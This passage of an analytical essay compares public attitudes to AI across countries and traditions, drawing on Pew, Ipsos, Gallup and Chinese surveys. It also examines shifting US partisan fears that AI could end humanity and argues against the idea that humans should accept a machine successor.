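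Song gives two more reasons. The *I Ching*, an ancient classic that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, presents constant change as the normal condition of the universe. All three traditions also emphasise self-cultivation, so a philosopher who hears that AI is dangerous may first ask what is wrong with the people building it.

The same essay contains some of the best objections to this account. Song writes that human-centred thinking is still common in industrialising China, which makes it doubtful that ordinary people are calm because they reject it. Many Chinese philosophers also doubt that machines will become more intelligent than humans, and they may be calm for that reason rather than because they accept living with a superior being. Confucian scholars are among the most alarmed, because robots that care for the old or replace relatives threaten the family ties their ethics depends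 on.

Big Think objects that early practitioners of these schools often criticized machines. In a story in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, an old gardener refuses a device for raising water because people who use machines develop machine-like hearts. Daoism includes both this gardener and the immortals, so it can make a reader wary of AI or relaxed about it, and we can't predict attitudes from the tradition alone.

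Chinese and Western thinkers may also differ less than this explanation requires. An essay from Georgetown University's Berkley Center compares Catholic ideas about being human with the Chinese distinction between *zhineng*, intelligence as a capability, and *zhihui*, wisdom. Cheng (2026), in *Reconsidering Intelligence*, likewise distinguishes artificial and human intelligence from *prajñā*, or Buddhist wisdom. Someone who separates intelligence from wisdom in this way can admire a machine's abilities and still deny that it has what matters most in a human mind.

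### Would these traditions accept a machine successor?

Someone could try to argue from the ideas Song describes to accepting the replacement of humanity:

1. Humans have no supreme place in the universe.
2. Everything changes, and nothing lasts for ever.
3. So we should not object if machines replace us.

Giving up the belief in human supremacy doesn't commit anyone to accepting a machine successor, because it removes only one of the objections. A family has no supreme place in the universe and will die out one day, but that is no reason for its members to hand their house over to machines.

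Confucians have an especially strong reason to object to human extinction, since it would leave no descendants to continue the family line or honour their ancestors. Song argues that AI is not a natural development, so Daoist respect for nature means guiding AI and sometimes suppressing it, even though Daoism's acceptance of change makes it seem more open to machine successors. Buddhists who welcome machines as sentient beings would still have to consider the deaths of all humans.

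None of the Chinese or Japanese writers discussed here endorses replacement. Song (2021), a collection of essays by nine Chinese philosophers, calls for a "multi-being planetary outlook". The Berggruen Institute's list of its contents includes an essay by Zeng Yi on a harmonious society of humans and AI. Japan's techno-animists also hope for coexistence, which requires that humans survive. Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) argues that Confucian and Daoist culture prepares China for superintelligence, but it is about which societies can best steer superintelligence, not about letting it take over.

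### Differences within East Asia

Chinese people seem warmer than Japanese people towards chatbots but cooler about dealing with robots. A general trait can't easily explain why the order reverses with the type of machine. In the chatbot study, Chinese participants scored higher than Japanese participants on animism and on seeing humanlike qualities in technology, which weakens the idea that Shinto makes the Japanese the friendliest to both kinds of machine. Those scores fit the chatbot result but not the robot one. Buddhism and Confucianism have influenced the whole region, so neither easily explains the reversal.

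Views of nature don't explain the difference well either. In a survey that Kureha cites, Chinese people tended to see nature as a resource, Koreans as a partner to live with, and the Japanese, like Americans, as scenery. If people treated robots as they treat nature, Koreans should be the friendliest to robots of the three East Asian groups, but in the comparisons described earlier they were less positive about robots than the Japanese.

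Familiarity with particular machines is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Japan is known for robot pets and companions, and the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice has had more than 600 million registered users. In a study described by Yam and colleagues, Korean parents objected less to robot tutors than Japanese or Spanish parents did, perhaps because they were familiar with online learning, which was already common in South Korea. But this evidence shows only that the products and the attitudes occur together. People may have signed up for Xiaoice because they already liked the idea of talking to a chatbot.

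## National differences in hope and worry about AI

Most of the robot and chatbot experiments compared only two or three countries, often using students or online volunteers. Four large survey projects on AI each cover at least 25 countries. They mainly measure general hope and worry and don't ask whether machines should succeed humans.

### The latest waves

The newest survey is the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, which covers 32 countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse. Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons are more nervous and less excited about AI than people in most other countries, so the division is between English-speaking countries and the rest rather than between West and East.

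The 2025 wave surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, on average, 52% said products and services that use AI made them excited and 53% said such products and services made them nervous. People answered the two questions separately, so they could say yes to both.

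Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) uses the same data to call Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic in the world. Its evidence is that more than 80% of people in each of Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. But someone who expects to lose their job to AI would also agree that it will change their life profoundly.

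*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey that asked a different question. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The survey included 28,333 people outside the United States and 5,023 Americans, but nobody in China. Interviewers visited people at home in most of the poorer countries and telephoned them in most of the richer ones. The table gives the results for 16 countries, and the last column shows how many people had heard or read a lot about AI.

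| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 45% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% | 19% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% | 52% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 18% |
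| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 12% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% | 46% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

South Korea had the lowest level of concern, which fits the idea that East Asians are more relaxed about AI. But concern in Japan was only one point lower than in Germany, and Swedes were as likely as South Koreans to be mainly excited. Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans and Italians. Italy and Germany, both in the European Union, differed almost as much as the United States and Japan.

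The share of Indians who were mainly concerned is low partly because about a quarter gave none of the three answers. Among those who gave one, about 26% were mainly concerned, close to the Japanese figure. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, so many may have had no feelings about it.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 83% expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, but only 46% were willing to trust it. People in emerging economies trusted it most. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, 30% of Australians said the benefits outweigh the risks, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

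### The World Risk Poll

Gallup runs the World Risk Poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In 2021, the year before the release of ChatGPT, Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories whether AI would "mostly help" or "mostly harm" people in their country over the next 20 years. It described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". The latest wave, in 2025, covered 143,459 people in 140 countries and territories. But Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) mentions AI only as a subject that earlier waves introduced, so the poll's best results on AI are still those from 2021.

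In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), 39% of people worldwide said AI would mostly help, 28% said it would mostly harm, and 30% had no opinion or did not know. The table shows selected results.

| Country or region | Mostly help | Mostly harm |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 15% |
| Finland | 67% | 19% |
| Japan | 62% | 13% |
| Germany | 59% | 20% |
| Sweden | 58% | 14% |
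| China | 56% | 13% |
| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% |
| United States | 32% | 34% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% |
| Central and Western Africa | 30% | 37% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% |

The most hopeful countries were mostly rich ones in East Asia and northern Europe. They included all three East Asian countries, as well as Finland, Germany and Sweden. People in Africa were the most fearful, and in Kenya 57% expected AI mostly to harm people.

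Kenya looks like one of the most worried countries in the World Risk Poll, but was slightly less concerned than the typical country in Pew's survey. Kenyans may have become less worried in the four years between the surveys. The questions also differ. Someone who expects robots to take jobs over the next 20 years might not be concerned about AI in daily life, especially if they don't encounter any. Pew also offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, which 43% of Kenyans chose. In the World Risk Poll, Gallup asked people to choose between help and harm, and accepted "neither" only if they volunteered it.

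### Who answers online surveys

Ipsos and the Melbourne researchers recruited people through online panels. In poorer countries, these panels overrepresent educated people in cities, who are probably more hopeful than their compatriots. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 44% of people with internet access thought AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of people without it, and the difference remained among people with similar levels of education.

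Only 31% of people in Southern Asia had used the internet in the month before that poll. If the worldwide gap in hope between people with and without internet access applied there, even a random sample of the region's internet users would overstate hope by about 11 percentage points. The panels could overstate it further, because they don't draw their members at random. Internet use has grown since 2021, so the error is probably smaller now.

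When online surveys compare rich and poor countries, they compare most of the public in the rich countries with a fairly privileged group in the poor ones. This helps to explain why Indonesia looks enthusiastic in Ipsos's results but not in Pew's, where only 14% were mainly excited and 32% were mainly concerned. Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* also describes the region's outlook as cautious.

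### Is Japan indifferent?

The Japanese seem unusually free of worry about AI, and their hope is average or high, depending on the question. In 2021, only 13% expected AI mostly to harm people, while 62% expected it mostly to help, one of the highest shares in the world. In 2025, 28% told Pew they were mainly concerned and 16% said they were mainly excited, the latter matching the median of the 25 countries.

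The 55% of Japanese who told Pew they were equally concerned and excited could include many indifferent people, because someone who felt neither emotion had no better answer to choose. The World Risk Poll gives less support to this explanation, since only 20% of Japanese people had no opinion or did not know, compared with 30% worldwide. People can also expect a technology to help without being excited about it.

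### Is China like other fast-growing countries?

China usually ranks near the top in surveys of optimism about AI. In an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 35% of Americans. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) cites these figures and describes China's optimism as similar to that of developing countries.

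In the World Risk Poll, China's results were almost identical to Sweden's and much more hopeful than those for Southern or Southeastern Asia. China may resemble other fast-growing countries only in polls of internet users. Online panels leave out the villagers who lower the averages for India and Indonesia, while China's optimism evidently extends beyond the people such panels reach.

Later waves of the World Risk Poll are a weaker test of the 2021 result because Gallup used an opt-in web panel in China in 2023 and 2025, though it used probability samples in nearly every other country. The large international surveys conducted since ChatGPT's release therefore include no random sample of Chinese opinion that could confirm that result.

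### AI as a threat to human survival

The most direct Chinese evidence on extinction comes from surveys of students, scholars and technical workers. Between May and July 2021, Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Kang Sun circulated a questionnaire about "strong AI", meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans in every respect. They distributed it partly through the messaging app WeChat and received 1,032 valid responses. About 29% of participants were AI scholars or developers, so the sample was far from typical of the Chinese public.

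In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report that 68% of participants thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, but 77% thought people should develop it. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% must have held both views. Someone can hold both consistently, for example by putting the chance of extinction at 1% and thinking the benefits are worth that risk. Participants may also have expected researchers to solve the problem first, and 69% thought strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans.

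Their written answers suggest that few hoped for a machine successor. Some listed "replacing humans" and "machine tyranny" among the dangers. Others, including some eminent scientists, listed replacing humans in demanding intellectual work among the benefits, but they evidently distinguished this from machines taking over the world.

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, the two most prestigious in China, and got a very different result. Only 17% were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% were not. Yet these students were about as positive about AI in general as Zeng and Sun's participants, with 80% agreeing that it would do more good than harm.

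Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between 17% and 68%. Zeng and Sun asked people to suppose that strong AI existed, whereas only half of Corvino and Li's students thought AI would ever become more intelligent than humans. People also agree more readily that a risk exists than that they are worried about it. General optimism was nearly the same in both groups, so it is a poor guide to whether people think AI could end humanity.

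The American comparisons in Corvino and Li's article don't all make Chinese students look calmer:

- Of the students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems. American polls found support of 51% to 61%.
- 31% of the students worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. In an American survey with the same wording, 72% worried little or not at all, so at most 28% worried more than that.
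- In a list of possible causes of extinction, the students ranked AI last, behind dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked it last in a nearly identical question.

The students seem less willing than Americans to stop AI development, but no less worried about their own lives. Their answers may also reflect what they thought was safe to say. They gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities can affect surveys in China.

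Support for a pause also depended on what it covered. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, describes an online survey about the open letter that called for a pause. According to Corvino and Li, 27% of participants supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% supported pausing all research on large models. But 91% wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in public services, so people who reject a pause may still want strict controls.

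*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, asked how far people agreed that "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity". This is easy to agree with, because it is only about what could happen if nobody controls AI. The questionnaire also includes statements about unemployment, loss of control over our lives and the manipulation of voters. An average of all four answers would not distinguish a country where people fear extinction from one where they fear job losses.

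The questionnaire also asks whether AI will help humanity deal with existential threats. A person might agree with both statements, expecting AI to prevent pandemics but also to create a new danger. People can't express both views when a question makes them choose between hope and worry.

### Income and economic growth

People in a growing economy may expect new technology to make them richer, while people in a rich, slow-growing one may have more to lose. The Melbourne study and Ipsos's results for Southeast Asia fit this explanation. The World Risk Poll contradicts it, since hope was highest in rich countries and lowest in several of the poorest regions.

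Pew's results show no clear relationship between national income and concern about AI. Concern was low in both India and South Korea, and high in both Brazil and the United States. The effect of national income seems to depend largely on who answers the survey and what it asks.

Expected economic gains may matter more than income to how people feel about AI. Ipsos found that excitement about AI seemed to correlate with a country's economic outlook. Americans, who are gloomy about AI, were the most likely to think it would hurt their economy. But expecting AI to hurt the economy is itself a worry about AI, so it can't fully explain why people worry.

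Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people are more positive about a technology in countries that lead its development, because those countries gain the most from it. China, Japan, South Korea and Germany fit this idea, but the United States, which has led the world in AI investment, does not.

### Trust in government

People may worry less if they trust their government to control AI. Pew asked about this directly. The published comparisons highlight countries with very different levels of trust, and those countries mostly fit the explanation:

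| Country | Trust their own country to regulate AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 32% |
| Israel | 72% | 21% |
| United States | 44% | 50% |
| Greece | 22% | 47% |

Poushter and colleagues also found that people who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Their enthusiasm could be a cause of this trust rather than a result of it, since someone who thinks AI is harmless will think it easy to regulate, even for a government they otherwise consider incompetent.

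Trust also depends on who is in power. In the United States, 54% of people who support or lean towards the Republican Party trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of those who support or lean towards the Democratic Party. Researchers could test whether trust affects worry by following the same people through a change of government. If it does, supporters of the losing party should become more concerned about AI.

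People can trust their government and still want it to regulate AI. Of Corvino and Li's students, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, although 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. They may be optimistic partly because they expect the state to intervene.

### Experience of AI

Within many countries, people who know more about AI are more positive about it. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Concern and excitement about AI* that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. As with contact with robots, people who were already enthusiastic may have been more likely to seek it out.

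The link between greater awareness of AI and less worry doesn't hold between countries. Among people who answered Pew's question, concern was slightly higher in countries where more people had heard a lot about AI, but the relationship across the 25 countries was weak (a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Americans and Japanese had heard nearly the same amount about AI, but Americans were almost twice as likely to be mainly concerned. South Koreans had heard much less and were the least concerned of all.

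Americans have also become more worried as AI has become more familiar. Pew Research Center found that the share who were mainly concerned about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. One reason may be that as people gain experience with AI, they also encounter its faults.

### Media coverage

What people hear about AI may affect their attitudes more than how much they hear. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) contrasts the optimism of Chinese policymakers and the public with Western worries about jobs and humanity. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) asks how willing the Chinese state is to share a gloomy view of existential risks with its citizens. If officials and the media rarely discuss extinction, people may not think of it when they answer a general question about AI.

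That would help explain why 68% of Zeng and Sun's participants recognised an existential risk when the questionnaire mentioned one. It can't be the whole explanation, because Corvino and Li also raised the subject and most of their students weren't worried. Neither team measured what participants had read or watched, so their results can't separate the influence of the media from that of education or politics.

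Shared media could also explain why English-speaking countries are similarly concerned about AI, since Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians read and watch many of the same things. But these countries also share a language and political traditions, and Greeks and Brazilians are just as concerned without sharing the language.

### Culture and religion

A shared East Asian culture doesn't explain the results well. Finland and Sweden have no tradition of animism comparable to Japan's, but in 2021 they were about as hopeful as Japan. Japan and South Korea also differed noticeably in 2025.

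Religion is a better-supported explanation of some national differences. In the World Risk Poll, 32% of people who said religion was important in their daily lives thought AI would mostly help, compared with 48% of those who said it was not. The gap remained among people with both internet access and a post-secondary education, where the figures were 47% and 64% respectively.

Part of that worldwide gap could come from differences between countries, since China is populous, secular and hopeful about AI. But the same pattern appeared within the United States, where 25% of people who considered religion important were hopeful, compared with 43% of the rest.

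Based on these figures, religion could account for roughly a third of the gap in hope about AI between the United States and Eastern Asia. In 2021, 58% of Americans said religion was important in their daily lives, compared with 17% of people in Eastern Asia. If only 17% of Americans had said so, and religious and nonreligious Americans had each kept the same views of AI, about 40% of Americans would have been hopeful instead of 32%, compared with 57% in Eastern Asia. This estimate assumes that the association is causal and that the question about religion means the same thing in both places. Its meaning may differ, because many people in China and Japan visit temples or honour their ancestors without calling themselves religious.

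Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that AI makes many people uneasy for theological reasons, but the pollsters didn't ask them why. A believer might object to machines that imitate beings made in God's image, or distrust the companies and governments that build AI. Religious Americans are also more conservative on average, and the poll's comparison doesn't separate the effects of religion and politics.

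## Political ideology and fear that AI will end humanity

American liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. We might expect conservatives to be more worried, because religious Americans are less hopeful about AI than other Americans, and conservatives are more religious on average than liberals.

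These figures measure fear, not acceptance of a machine successor. The 56% of conservatives who didn't say they were concerned may think extinction is unlikely, or trust God or the government to prevent it. Probably very few of them want machines to take over.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

Conservatives were at first three points more concerned than liberals, but liberals were later 17 points more concerned than conservatives. Whether chance could explain this 20-point swing depends on how many people were in each group. A May 2026 poll of 2,059 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov included 556 liberals and 643 conservatives. A poll of 1,000 people with the same proportions would include about 270 liberals and 312 conservatives, so it is reasonable to assume 300 in each group.

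If shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members give an answer, the margin of error on the gap between them is:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For 2026 this is 1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39/300 + 0.44 × 0.56/300), or about eight points.

Weighting increases the error because it counts some people's answers more than others'. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 adults, so the survey is only as precise as an unweighted survey of about 790. If YouGov's weighting has a similar effect, its margins of error are about 29% wider than the formula gives.

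| Difference | Size | Margin of error | Margin allowing for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in 2023 | 3 points | 8 | 10 |
| Gap in 2026 | 17 points | 8 | 10 |
| Rise among liberals | 19 points | 8 | 10 |
| Fall among conservatives | 1 point | 8 | 10 |
| Change in the gap | 20 points | 11 | 14 |

So chance could easily explain the 2023 gap, but not the 2026 gap or the rise among liberals. Even with only 110 people in each group, a 17-point gap would just exceed the wider margin. If the 2023 figures come from the larger of YouGov's two polls that April, which had 20,810 respondents, the three-point gap was probably real, though tiny.

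The formula doesn't cover errors from using an opt-in panel, though a constant bias from 2023 to 2026 would not create a trend. The preceding questions don't seem to affect the answers much either. In April 2023, two YouGov polls asked about AI ending the human race after different questions, and 46% of respondents were concerned in both.

Most of the rise in concern among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, must be a change of opinion. Some of it may have come from people who already feared AI starting to call themselves liberals, which would raise the figure without anyone becoming more afraid. But for this to explain the whole rise, about a third of all liberals in 2026 would have to be newcomers, every one of them concerned.

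That change probably came late. The share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was down to 37% in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, and back up to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025).

### Polls that compare the parties

Most pollsters report results by party instead of ideology. Since some Democrats are moderate or conservative, we might expect smaller gaps between the parties than between liberals and conservatives.

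Several polls seem to contradict YouGov's trend. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found almost identical levels of concern in the two parties. Tech Brew (2025) lists three other polling groups that found similar agreement. Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

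Other polls from 2026 do show a difference. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico in which Public First asked 2,064 adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,401 registered voters on September 18–21, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the share in each party who called AI's risks very serious.

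The table lists these results by date. It also includes the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 and a YouGov poll of registered voters that the radio company iHeart reported in *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023).

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI could threaten the future of humanity | 60% of Biden voters | 70% of Trump voters | −10 |
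| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| 2023 (Pew) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 (Pew) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| February–March 2026 (YouGov) | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| February–March 2026 (Annenberg) | AI will affect the US negatively over ten years | 45% | 38% | +7 |
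| June–July 2026 (Annenberg) | AI will affect the US negatively over ten years | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| September 2026 (Politico) | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | +10 |
| September 2026 (Economist/YouGov) | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |

Most of the conflict between these results comes from when the surveys were done. Republicans were more worried in all three results from 2023. The parties were equally worried in 2025, as their positions were reversing, and Democrats were more worried in every result from 2026. On Pew Research Center's question, concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025.

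Question wording explains much of the variation among the 2026 polls. The Economist/YouGov figures include only people who gave the strongest answer, whereas Politico's include everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Many Republicans may see some danger but hesitate to call it very serious. AI's risks also include faked videos and lost jobs, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure a difference in fear of extinction.

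The Annenberg Public Policy Center's question is the furthest from asking about extinction, because a person can expect AI to help the country for ten years and destroy it later. About a third of each party expected equal amounts of good and harm, but people who gave that answer could still differ in how much harm they expect. With 510 to 654 people in each party, the margin of error on these gaps is about seven points after allowing for weighting, so neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. The second wave does not independently confirm the first, because 1,241 people answered both.

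September may also have been an unusual month, because the Politico poll followed public warnings from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had all called for slower development. Soon afterwards, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". If liberals reacted more strongly to the news, part of their lead could be temporary.

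### Do voters follow their leaders?

People who haven't thought much about an issue often adopt the view of politicians they trust. AI is such an issue, since few voters in The Argument's June poll ranked it among their top issues. Trump has dismissed warnings that AI could end humanity, so Republicans who follow him can be expected to worry less. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans and 57% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement viewed AI favourably, compared with 43% of all voters.

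But conservatives' fear of extinction fell by only one point after 2023, so they can't have moved far towards Trump's view. Perhaps their fear would have risen without him, since they heard the same warnings as liberals.

Republicans also don't follow Trump closely on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance but only 40% approved of his AI policy, with 42% unsure. On AI, 73% of Republicans prioritised safety and 18% innovation. Many didn't know where Trump stood: 42% thought he put innovation first, 28% safety, and the rest weren't sure. A Republican who wrongly believes Trump puts safety first might feel reassured without agreeing with his actual view.

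Republican opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54% between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two survey waves, although Trump treats AI development as a national priority. This is another sign that Republicans' views on AI are independent of his, but people can support the industry and still oppose a data centre near their homes.

The shift is mostly among liberals, so a reaction against Trump is a more plausible explanation than obedience to him. In the September poll, 86% of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy. Liberals who distrust him may conclude that a technology he promotes is dangerous. Researchers could test both explanations by telling a random half of a sample that Trump dismisses the risk of extinction, then asking everyone how concerned they are.

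### Distrust of companies and government

People fear a dangerous technology more when they don't trust those who control it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports how many Americans had little or no confidence in the two institutions with the most control over AI. Its 2026 figures come from a February survey of 5,119 adults.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
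|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |

Both changes could help explain why liberals became more afraid. The change in distrust of government is much larger. Republicans were 16 points more distrustful than Democrats in 2024, but Democrats were 13 points more distrustful than Republicans in 2026. Democrats' greater distrust also extends beyond AI. In YouGov's poll of February and March 2026, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, while 77% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats trusted the military to do so. Democrats don't distrust regulators in general, however. Pew Research Center found that 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI, more than trusted the US to do so.

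Conservatives' fear of extinction stayed level between 2023 and 2026 while their distrust of government fell, so distrust doesn't fully explain their fear. If distrust turned directly into fear, conservatives should have been clearly more afraid than liberals in 2023, with a Democrat in the White House, and less afraid by 2026. Perhaps distrust makes people fear for humanity only when combined with something else, such as evidence that AI is becoming powerful. Conservatives would then have had more reason to fear AI as it improved, but less reason to fear the people in charge of it, and the two changes could have cancelled out.

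Distrust of AI companies is too common to clearly distinguish the left from the right. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Regulation and other complaints about AI

People sometimes doubt that a problem is serious because they dislike the usual solution. A conservative who opposes government regulation might therefore resist the idea that AI could kill everyone. The parties differ widely on regulating AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's later survey wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it.

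But conservatives were already wary of regulation in 2023, when they feared extinction about as much as liberals did. A long-standing attitude can't explain a recent change unless something made it relevant to AI, such as AI laws becoming a subject of party conflict. Only 9% of Republicans thought the government had done too much about AI. Fear may also lead people to want regulation. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters, who saw more danger, wanted to pause AI development, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

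Liberals have other complaints about AI that could spill over into their answers about extinction. YouGov asked about technology's effects on society, and these concerns divided the parties far more than human survival did:

| Concerned about technology's effect on | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 75% | 39% |
| Economic inequality | 70% | 44% |
| Discrimination | 70% | 44% |
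| Moral values | 63% | 75% |

Someone who dislikes AI because it uses too much electricity may answer "concerned" to every question about AI, so liberals' answers on extinction could partly reflect a general dislike of it. People also object to AI's effect on work. The Washington Times (2026) cites an Axios-Harris poll in which 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to hurt their careers or wages.

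Liberals who have tried AI also use it less than conservatives who have. YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. It isn't clear that using AI less makes liberals more afraid of it. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By 2026 frequent users were the least negative group in the Annenberg survey, though that survey didn't ask about extinction. Liberals may use AI less because they dislike it.

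Liberals are also younger on average than conservatives, and worry has recently grown most among young people, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Age could therefore explain part of the trend.

### Religion among conservatives

Religion can't explain a 20-point swing in three years, because Americans' religious beliefs change slowly. It could still affect how afraid conservatives are at any one time, though belief in human uniqueness and trust in God's protection should have opposite effects.

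The evidence on religion is also mixed. In 2023, evangelicals were more likely than other Christians to agree strongly that AI could threaten humanity. In Clearer Thinking's study, spirituality was one of only two personal characteristics that predicted concern about AI to more than a negligible degree, though the whole model explained just 8% of the variation. But in the Fox News poll, 52% of Catholics viewed AI favourably, nine points more than voters as a whole, despite their Church's warnings.

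If religion makes conservatives more afraid and Trump makes them less afraid, the two influences could offset each other and leave the figures nearly flat, from 45% to 44%. Pollsters would have to compare devout and secular conservatives in the same survey to find out.

### Divisions on the right

Conservatives who write about AI disagree sharply. Toscano and Stone wrote their report for the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life and has campaigned against Republican leaders over AI regulation. Those leaders tried twice to add a ban on state AI regulation to other bills. After both attempts failed, Trump signed an order telling his AI adviser, the investor David Sacks, to help draft a national policy that would place few burdens on companies.

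The case for developing AI quickly is mainly about national strength. Sacks argues that America must have the most AI infrastructure and cut red tape so that its companies win. This argument doesn't depend on machines replacing humans. A supporter can believe that AI will always be a tool and that the real danger is China having a better one. Successionists also want AI to advance quickly, but for a different reason.

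Populists such as the Republican senator Josh Hawley think AI serves a rich elite. Hawley calls it "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Religious critics object to machines taking over human roles even where nobody loses money. Generous payments to everyone who lost a job to AI would address much of the populist complaint but little of the religious one, because people, whom these critics believe to be made in God's image, would still have given up work, friendship or judgement to machines.

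Toscano and Stone showed voters quotations without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment", 44% with Hawley's attack, 38% with Altman's hope that AI will speed up science, and 35% with Sacks's call to cut red tape. These results suggest that voters prefer caution to speed, although the Pope's call for morality is easy to agree with. None of the quotations was about machines replacing humanity, and the percentages combine voters of all parties.

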